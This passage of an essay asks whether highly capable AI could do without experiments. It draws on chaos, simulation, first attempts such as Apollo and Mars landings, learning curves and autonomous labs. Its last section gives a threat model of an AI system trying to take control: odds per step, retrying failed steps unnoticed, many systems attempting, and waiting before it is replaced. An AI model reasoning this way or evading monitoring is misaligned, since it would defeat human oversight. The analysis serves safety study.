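Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements divides δ by ten, which extends the forecast by the same amount, ln(10) ÷ λ. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day and each tenfold improvement adds about 6.6 days. To forecast 30 days further ahead, forecasters would need measurements about 33,000 times as accurate.

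For weather, even this is too optimistic. Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 made the "butterfly effect" famous, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts. In 1969 he argued that forecasts have a limit that better observations can't remove, because errors in small features of the air, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Each time the size of the smallest observed features is halved, the forecast gains less extra time than it did from the previous halving. If each halving adds 63% as much time as the one before, as a standard theory of turbulence suggests, then endless halvings add only 2.7 times as much time in total as the first. Some AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, so experiments on them could make the weather look more predictable than it is.

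In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that some skills have a low ceiling. No measurement is perfect, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale. They put the limit for weather at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than the historical average for the date. More intelligence would not help much with such predictions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to people. Groups of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing by a factor of 2.7 in less than a second. AI Impacts therefore dismisses the idea that an AI system could set off a long, exactly planned chain of events by saying something to one person.

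In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, according to an estimate quoted in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. An error the size of an atom, about 0.1 nanometres, would grow to 2.4 centimetres after 12 hits, nearly the width of the ball.

Yet some people are very good at pinball. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* reply that professionals catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and so keep it away from the disks. One comment quotes a claim that they can play for days without losing a ball. These players don't need to predict 12 hits, because they can see the ball and act again after every shot.

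Frequent correction works because exponential growth has little effect over short periods. Balancing a broom on one's palm is a simpler case. A broom isn't chaotic, but its errors also grow exponentially, with λ equal to about 3.5 per second for a broom 1.2 metres long. Without correction, a tilt of a thousandth of a degree grows about 36,000-fold in three seconds, and the broom falls. If a person corrects it every fifth of a second, errors only double between corrections. Fusion reactors keep extremely hot, turbulent gas in place by the same method, using electronics that react much faster than a person.

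AI Impacts accepts that a system can be controlled even if it can't be predicted. The controller must be able to affect the system in the same way as the disturbances do, and must act faster than errors grow. For weather, this would mean daily adjustments to the inputs, such as seeding clouds. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also apply to humans, who plan successfully all the time. Showing that a superintelligence could do little better would require showing that people have already found most of the regularities that make planning possible.

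The reply succeeds against the claim that chaos puts a general limit on what intelligence can achieve. But steering depends on constant observation of the real system. It replaces a long forecast with many small corrections, each based on the result of the last, which closely resembles trial and error. It also requires that mistakes can still be corrected when they appear. However, many things people want to design, such as bridges, are not noticeably chaotic. Engineers can also often work with statistics, which may remain predictable when individual events do not. A bridge designer needs to know how strong the worst storm in a century is likely to be, not when it will come.

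### The case against simulation as a route to superintelligence

AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI system could become superhuman at practical tasks in a similar way, by training in a simulated world. He grants that simulation was good enough for the robot hand, but expects the difficulty to rise exponentially as tasks get more complex.

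Lee argues that for many problems "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation." One reason is that some simulations would have to include people. A self-driving car has to understand a police officer who is directing traffic, and simulating the officer accurately would mean simulating a brain. Another reason is that the starting state may be unknown. An AI system planning an invasion could not deduce the number of enemy troops or their morale. A third reason is that a simulation may omit causes of failure that nobody has thought of. The designers of a simulated rocket have to leave many things out, and to choose safely they must already know how rockets fail. If they have never considered that fuel may slosh about in its tank, they may fail to account for it in both the rocket's design and the simulator.

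Lee's main example is the self-driving company Waymo, which said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, the cars crashed much less often than average human drivers but still had trouble with unusual traffic and didn't carry passengers on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. This fits Lee's view that progress needs real data, although outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from road driving rather than simulation.

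The best answer is that a simulation doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. OpenAI's robot hand learned from simulated cubes that were all slightly inaccurate, because together they covered enough of the possibilities. A car could likewise practise with thousands of crudely simulated police officers who behave in different ways, without a model of anyone's brain. Simulations can also reveal failures that nobody programmed in. Sloshing follows from the laws of fluids, so an engineer who simulates the fuel as a fluid will see it slosh even if she hadn't thought of it. Some of the data that Lee wants gathered already exists in the records of earlier rockets and of roads.

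This answer weakens Lee's argument considerably, but parts of it survive. Varying a simulation prepares a learner only for the kinds of variation it includes, and varying the size of a hinged handle would never have produced a screw thread. The engineer will not see the fuel slosh if she modeled it as a solid block to save computing time. A wrongly ordered part doesn't follow from any law of physics. For failures like these, somebody has to test real parts or leave a margin large enough to survive them.

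### Success at the first full attempt

A *first full attempt* is the first time people use a complete system for its purpose, whether or not they have already tested its parts. Some famous first full attempts succeeded, but this does not show that thought alone was enough, because earlier tests of the parts may have involved trial and error.

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having exploded one of that design before. The bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium at another to start a chain reaction. Physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory had measured how uranium behaves as it approaches that point, and had fired the gun many times with material that couldn't explode. To allow for what they didn't know, they had also chosen a crude design that wasted nearly all of its uranium but didn't depend on delicate timing. They could hardly have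 run a full test, because there was barely enough enriched uranium for a single bomb.

The laboratory had planned a gun for plutonium too. In 1944, however, Emilio Segrè's group found that the first plutonium from a reactor gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples. In a gun, the chain reaction would start too early and blow the material apart before it released much energy. Los Alamos switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The physicists had trusted calculation for the uranium gun, but they were still unsure of implosion after many experiments on parts of the design, so they tested a complete device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Their guesses about its power had ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the result was a little over 20,000.

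Calculation could also fail badly. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside would hardly react.

The Wright brothers, often cited as patient tinkerers, avoided a lot of trial and error by using a wind tunnel. Their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than published figures led them to expect. That autumn they tested about 200 small model wings in a wooden box with a fan. They also worked out that a number engineers had used for over a century to calculate air pressure was about 50% too high. Their next glider flew well, and they learned to steer by making between 700 and 1,000 glides with it in 1902.

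By the time the Wright brothers built a powered aircraft, they had already tested the wings, the controls and their own skill as pilots. Only the engine and propellers were new. They had calculated that they needed eight horsepower, and the engine gave them about twelve. They flew low over soft sand. Even so, the first attempt, on 14 December 1903, lasted three and a half seconds and ended in a stall that damaged the machine. Three days later they made four flights, the longest of 59 seconds. It took them until 1905, and well over a hundred more flights, to build an aircraft they could reliably turn and land.

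Apollo 11, in July 1969, was the first attempt to land people on the Moon. Five robotic Surveyor spacecraft had already landed there, while two others had failed. Apollo 9 had tried out the lunar lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 16 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The main untested steps were the last part of the descent, the landing and the take-off.

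Simulator rehearsals helped flight controllers handle a fault that had never occurred in the simulators. In a rehearsal shortly before the launch, instructors triggered a computer alarm, and the controllers unnecessarily called off the simulated landing, then wrote down what to do about every such alarm. During the real descent, the new fault overloaded the computer and set off alarms of the same family. The controllers checked their list and told the crew to continue. The mission also had safety margins, since the software dropped less important work when overloaded, the crew could abort until late in the descent, and the lander carried spare fuel. Neil Armstrong used most of this fuel to fly past a field of boulders, and landed with less than a minute's worth left.

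These cases are famous partly because they went well, so they overstate how often first attempts succeed. The record of Mars landings is fairer because it includes everyone who tried. No one can rehearse a complete Mars landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air is about a hundred times as dense. Radio signals also take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can step in if something goes wrong. The table shows the first attempt by each country or agency up to 2021.

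| First attempt by | Spacecraft | Earlier trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Mars 2, 1971 | Landings on the Moon and Venus | Crashed |
| United States | Viking 1, 1976 | Landings on the Moon, parachute tests at high altitude | Worked for six years |
| United Kingdom | Beagle 2, 2003 | Tests of parts | Landed but never made contact |
| European Space Agency | Schiaparelli, 2016 | A landing on Saturn's moon Titan, tests of parts | Crashed |
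| China | Tianwen-1, 2021 | Landings on the Moon, parachute tests at high altitude | Landed and released a working rover |

Two of the five worked. Both programmes had already landed on the Moon, but so had the Soviet Union, and five cases are too few to show which preparations mattered. The two successful spacecraft could also wait in orbit and study the ground before landing, which Mars 2 could not. Viking's controllers postponed the landing by more than two weeks because photographs showed that the planned site was too rough.

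Schiaparelli crashed in large part because the engineers' simulation underestimated how violently the craft would swing when its parachute opened. The swinging overwhelmed a rotation sensor for about a second, and the computer calculated that the craft was below ground level. The computer then released the parachute and shut off the braking rockets while the craft was still almost four kilometres up. The engineers had tested many of the parts, but had never exposed them together to that much swinging.

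A programme can also fail after earlier successes. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, after three successful landings. In 2012 it lowered the rover Curiosity to the surface on cables from a hovering platform, a completely new method that worked the first time. The engineers had tested the parachute in a huge wind tunnel, flown the radar on aircraft and simulated the whole descent many times.

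### Learning curves in production

Getting something to work once is only the start of learning how to make it well. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the American engineer Theodore Wright, no relation of the brothers, reported that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In its usual modern form, the rule says that the nth unit costs

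C × n^(−b)

where C is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a fall of 20% means that b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 11,000. Similar curves, with different percentages, fit many other products.

If experience causes these falls, then people learn things by making the product that its designers could not, or at least did not, work out. But the same kind of curve can appear even when nobody learns from production. Suppose that better materials cut a product's cost by 10% every year, however many units the factory makes, and that the total number ever made grows by 40% a year. The total then doubles about every two years, and the cost falls by nearly 20% in that time. On a graph this looks just like Wright's curve. Lower costs can also increase production,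 since a cheaper product sells more.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy and colleagues compared formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's rule was the most accurate, but a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. Output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so the two rules were hard to tell apart with this data.

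The Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered ships and aircraft for military reasons, not because they had become cheaper. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway. American shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about eight months to about six weeks. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found that earlier studies had missed a lot of investment in new equipment, and that accounting for it reduced the apparent effect of learning by about half.

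Experience seems to have some effect of its own. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years with almost no new investment. Workers may have learned many small things that no engineer would have thought to write down.

In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) traced most of a large chemical company's cost savings to small research projects. The company did more of this research on products it expected to make in large amounts, so costs fell fastest where output was highest, even though production itself didn't lower them. The company's researchers still had to run experiments, so the case is much stronger evidence against learning by producing than against learning by trial.

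## Whether a highly capable AI system could skip experiments

Kelly wrote his essay on The Technium in reply to a particular story. In the story, an AI system smarter than any human appears one day and takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. It needs only a few more hours to work out how to design new proteins, and it emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later, it has proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines. Kelly's word for the belief behind this story is "thinkism", the idea that thinking well enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. His argument against it has three premises:

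1. Practical goals, such as curing cancer or stopping ageing, depend on facts that existing data don't contain.
2. Only experiments can supply those facts.
3. Experiments take calendar time, which faster thought doesn't shorten.

If all three are true, progress towards these goals will stay close to the pace that the world allows, however intelligent the system is.

Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and he hopes it would do so significantly. He denies only that the discoveries would be instant. His premises support that denial, but not his advice that readers can relax. To support that advice, he would also have to show that science already runs nearly as fast as physical processes allow. If laboratories spend most of their time on things other than waiting for cells to grow, progress could become many times faster before reaching that limit.

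Yudkowsky and Soares in effect answer him on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book, where they list several ways more thought can shorten the wait for results.

### What existing data already contain

One of their replies is that earlier observations often already hold the answer. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers lose circulation in the cold. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without running an experiment. A small trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in people with the more common form of the syndrome.

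This is a counterexample to the claim that useful facts are always missing from existing data. A system that had read every medical paper could probably find many more such links. But Swanson's suggestion was still a hypothesis, and doctors needed the trial to find out whether it was correct.

Kelly overstates his own example, particle physics, when he says that without a collider even physicists a thousand times smarter "will know nothing new". Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider didn't find it until 2012. But the theory didn't give the particle's mass, and some rival theories didn't include the particle. Rereading old data can't separate hypotheses that predict the same data, as when Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the three frames of a falling apple.

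### Faster tests, parallel tests and better instruments

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a strong reasoner could look for a faster test that is about as reliable as the slow one. This has gone wrong in medicine. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. A heart recording could show within days whether a drug suppressed them. A large trial then counted deaths instead, and over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

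A quick measurement can replace a slow one only when people know how the two are related, and they usually learn this by making both. Researchers have done this for HIV, so they can judge a drug by the amount of virus in the blood after some weeks instead of waiting years to count deaths. The reply is therefore strongest in fields with a long record of slow trials.

Another reply is that the system could run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of about 30 tests will be right about 99% of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If every test of a drug uses mouse cells, and the drug affects human cells differently, the majority will be wrong even with a thousand tests.

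One experiment can also answer many questions if someone can untangle the results. Since 2014 biologists have been able to disable about 18,000 human genes in one batch of cells, a different gene in each cell. They then read the DNA of the surviving cells to see which of the 18,000 changes are missing. This reply is sound, and it agrees with the earlier result that ten well-designed experiments can replace 999. But combining tests works only when they can share a container. It wouldn't work for testing many drugs in one patient, because nobody could tell which of them helped.

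Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of how better methods and instruments can speed up research. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The whole project ran only about 1.15 times as fast as planned, so it is a modest example. Later progress is better evidence, since a little over a decade afterwards a machine could read a human genome within days for about $1,000. But faster DNA sequencing doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a tumour to grow.

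They also imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI system could direct its experiments without waiting for human technicians. Developing such a bacterium would itself take experiments.

These replies show that calendar time can be shortened, but only to a minimum. Some experiments can't be planned until an earlier result is known, so a project takes at least as long as its longest chain of such experiments. Kelly's example of ageing shows how much this minimum depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose a treatment gave 80-year-olds the health of 60-year-olds. Roughly 5% of 80-year-olds die within a year, compared with roughly 1% of 60-year-olds. In a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would therefore expect about 50 deaths without the treatment and 10 with it, which would be enough to show that it worked. A treatment that slowed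 ageing slightly would need a much longer trial, and a side effect that takes twenty years to appear couldn't be found in a one-year trial of any size.

### Designs that work under several hypotheses

The reply that departs furthest from Kelly is that a designer can sometimes do without the missing fact. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true. Their example is the GPS satellites, which they describe as carrying one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

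The physicist Neil Ashby gives a slightly different account. Einstein's theories predicted that a clock on a 1977 test satellite would gain 446.5 parts in a trillion over a clock on the ground. That is a gain of 38.6 microseconds a day, and light travels 11.6 kilometres in 38.6 microseconds. Some of the people involved doubted the prediction, so the engineers built in a correction that they could switch on after launch. They let the clock run without it for about 20 days, measured a gain of 442.5 parts in a trillion, and switched the correction on.

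The switch let the engineers launch before everyone agreed, so the reply holds in this case. But they still ran the experiment in orbit, where they could correct a wrong guess just by sending a command from the ground.

The method covers only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. If the ten best guesses have a combined probability of 90%, the device will fail one time in ten. The number of cases to cover can also grow quickly, since ten separate yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 possible combinations. Ten switches can handle all of them if each uncertainty affects a different part, but a drug is a single molecule and can't be adjusted this way.

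### How much faster a project could go

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the limit on fast thinking with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours travelling to and from a shop on horseback and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 1.2, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

Research projects work in the same way. Let e be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments, s the number of times faster that thought becomes, and k the factor by which experiment time falls. The project then becomes faster by

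1 ÷ (e ÷ k + (1 − e) ÷ s)

If experiments take a third of the total time and only thought becomes 1,000 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.3333 + 0.0007), or about 3. If the system also needs only a tenth of the experiment time, the speed-up is about 29. The table shows other cases, all with thought 1,000 times as fast.

| Share of the project spent on experiments | All the experiment time still needed | A tenth of it needed | A hundredth of it needed |
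|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 92 | 526 |
| One third | 3.0 | 29 | 250 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 110 |

Once thought is fast, making it even faster adds little by itself. If experiments take a third of a project's time, making thought ten times as fast speeds up the project 2.5 times, and making it 1,000 times as fast speeds up the project only about 3 times. Nearly all further speedup has to come from needing less experiment time. Kelly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about which column of the table applies, though all three could accept every number in it.

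The formula's total includes only thinking time and experiment time. Real projects also involve waiting for deliveries, permits and money, and this waiting should count as experiment time unless thinking can shorten it.

The formula also measures only how long one project takes. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. If a better reasoner could raise that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, even if each drug took just as long to reach patients.

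### Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Sotala

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between the two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things are scarce. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow things down. Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back a great deal at first, but he thinks intelligent systems will find ways around many of them over time, though not around the laws of physics.

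Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. By the formula above, this already assumes a large saving in experiments. If experiments take up a third of the time now, the system would have to cut the time spent on them to about 30% of its current level, or to about a ninth if they take up 90%. Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that the same people often make several of them, so talent must matter. He also notes that scientists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. At least part of that delay was presumably due to a lack of ideas.

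Amodei adds in a footnote that AI systems will keep getting smarter, but the other factors will limit what the extra intelligence achieves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that it is hard to be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is fair, but the opposite view is equally hard to be confident in. The laboratory cases below give some evidence on individual bottlenecks.

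Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to change the buildings' layout and reorganise the work. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, developers can learn only as fast as they can safely test in real use.

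One of their examples is a program from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A careful reasoner might have found this mistake without a trial, since the list of inputs was enough to reveal it. So the case doesn't show that a better reasoner would have needed a trial, even though people did.

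Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is stronger for medicine than for some other goals. A hospital won't use a treatment before regulators and doctors trust it. A company that improves its own software, or someone who ignores the law, doesn't have to wait for that kind of trust.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala draws on research showing that people become experts only when they can practise and get good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become experts, but stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't, and may judge little better than beginners after years of experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that the domain must also contain regularities to learn. Without them, neither practice nor intelligence will help much.

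Sotala then asks whether people are already close to the limits of prediction. His main evidence that they aren't is a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events. The best volunteers, the "superforecasters", had no special knowledge of most of the topics, yet they did better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. The tournament used Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with 0.5 for guessing. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25, about what someone would score by giving the right answer a probability of 65% every time. The other volunteers scored 0.37, which is equivalent to a probability of about 57%.

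The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the others were about events 100 days ahead. This is good evidence that careful thought can get more out of the same public information. It doesn't show that thought can do so without trials, because the volunteers answered many questions and learned how each one turned out.

Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do not put a meaningful ceiling on AI, and that nobody has found a useful minimum time for reaching superhuman ability. He therefore considers it plausible that an AI system could become a major power within days or weeks. The lack of a known minimum is weak support for this, because a speed that nobody has ruled out may still be unlikely.

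### AI systems in real laboratories

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells, without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round.

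In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months. Their best mixture produced a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

They report a total of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, though their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates. Even 28,008 is a very large number of trials for one protein.

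From existing knowledge, GPT-5 had proposed several of the ingredients that made the best published mixture cheap before the team showed it that work. But knowing which ingredients are promising isn't enough to determine the right amounts, and the ingredients affect each other. The model still tested 7,809 mixtures in the last round alone.

The project's timing counts against Kelly's third premise. Each reaction was meant to run for about 20 hours, so six consecutive rounds would take at least 120 hours, or five days. The project took about 36 times as long. The rest of the time went on work such as running hundreds of plates on a limited number of machines, buying ingredients and fixing problems. More robots and better planning could shorten much of this work without speeding up the reactions.

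People also did essential work. Early on, repeated measurements of the same mixture differed by more than 40%, and the staff changed the stock solutions so the robots could measure them out more accurately. Before the fourth round, they switched to a better DNA template and cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper on the best published mixture. Results then improved sharply, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model's reasoning.

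The project also shows a weakness of quick parallel tests. The robots used tiny wells, which let in less oxygen than the larger tubes the team used to measure final costs. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the two cheapest in tubes had the lowest yields in the wells. The mixture with the highest yield in the wells cost $466 per gram in tubes, compared with $422 for the cheapest. All the wells had the same fault, so testing in more of them would not have corrected it.

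Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* presents the view of Ginkgo's chief executive that the success came from running experiments around the clock and sharing data between many parallel hypotheses, rather than from the model being smarter than scientists. Ginkgo has an interest in this explanation because it sells laboratory time, but the number of trials is consistent with this explanation.

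**Proteins that bind to a target.** In other tasks, AI has greatly cut the number of trials. Many drugs and medical tests depend on a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. Naughton explains in *How to Design Antibodies* that scientists used to screen billions of candidates to find a few good binders, but for many targets they can now find one after testing tens of computer designs. The saving in time is proportionally smaller, because a laboratory can screen billions of candidates at once. A program called BindCraft accounts for much of the reduction in trials. It runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, from a shape that should fit the target to a chain of amino acids, so it relies on the same archive of experimental structures.

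Language models can now operate such tools. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* reports that Anthropic's Claude designed 1,320 binders for the company Adaptyv Bio, starting from a procedure experts had written. In laboratory tests, 354 (26.8%) bound to their targets. At that rate, ten designs would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But the rate was 80% for one target and zero for another, so the average doesn't reliably predict success on a difficult target.

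In October 2026 the investment research firm Citrini claimed to have used Claude to design an antidote to scorpion venom. Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours. The team sent 211 of them to two laboratories, and 17 bound to one of the five toxins. Nobody has tested whether any of the 17 stops the venom from working, in cells or in animals. A Danish specialist told The Verge that finding something that binds to such toxins is relatively easy, and that turning it into a medicine is the hard part. AI saved trials at the stage with the most data to learn from, but the later stages have much less data and much slower tests.

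**Whole virus genomes.** The chemical information service CAS describes a project at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers built nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% is impressive for whole genomes. However, CAS expects that as genomes get longer, the number of designs people must build and test will rise much faster than the cost of computing. For example, if each stretch of DNA carries its own risk of a fatal error, doubling the length squares the chance of success, reducing it from about one in 19 to about one in 350.

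**The enzyme system of September 2026.** Anthropic's most publicised result depended on reading existing data. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes, which encode enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study.

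One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA next to one of these genes and a second gene of unknown function, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the arrangement ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme was already known and the arrangement around it was new. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

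Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had studied them for four years. The group had identified the related RNA molecules more than a year earlier, from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

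The group had not published this work, but Mestre had uploaded drafts of it to Claude. He says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that he has no proof the model used them. He also suspects that Anthropic's scientists may have known about the sequences and guided the search. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

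Claude's 21 hours aren't comparable to Mestre's four years, because Mestre says he found the enzymes at the start of those four years and spent the rest studying them. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they also did nearly 20,000 hours of work, about ten years for a person working full time.

In both accounts, the arrangement was already in data that other people had gathered. If Anthropic is right about how Claude found it, the case supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view of how much old data can contain. If Claude did draw on Mestre's drafts, it relied on other people's analysis as well as their data. Either way, people still have to run experiments to learn what ART does, as Kelly would expect.

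### An AI system's own first attempt

If trials are necessary, AI systems need them too. Some people fear that a very capable system could take control from humans. Its first full attempt would be unprecedented, and people might notice and resist. If the plan had ten steps that the system had never tried, each with a 95% chance of success, the whole plan would work only about 60% of the time. On this view, the first attempt might well fail and give people a warning.

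One reply is that the system could rehearse parts of the task separately, as engineers did before the first Moon landing. Many of the skills it would need, such as writing software, persuading people and managing projects, are also useful in ordinary work, so it could practise them openly. But it couldn't easily test how people and institutions would react once they understood what was happening.

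The plan would be much more likely to succeed if the system could retry any failed step once without being noticed. Each step would then succeed 99.75% of the time, and the whole plan about 97.5%. Good monitoring matters because it prevents such retries, even if it doesn't make any single step harder.

There may also be many systems. If 20 of them each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. The attempts would probably not be independent, though, since people would take precautions after the first failures they noticed. A patient system might therefore wait until its chances were better, unless it expected its developers to replace it first.

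Humans face the same problem when they try to make such a system safe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) Yudkowsky argues that people will have to make a dangerously capable system safe on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They can practise on weaker systems, but a system that has no chance of taking control may behave well for that reason alone. Results from weaker systems would then have the same limitation as results from an incomplete simulation. People would learn more from a system's failed attempt to take control, provided the damage was limited and they recognised the attempt.
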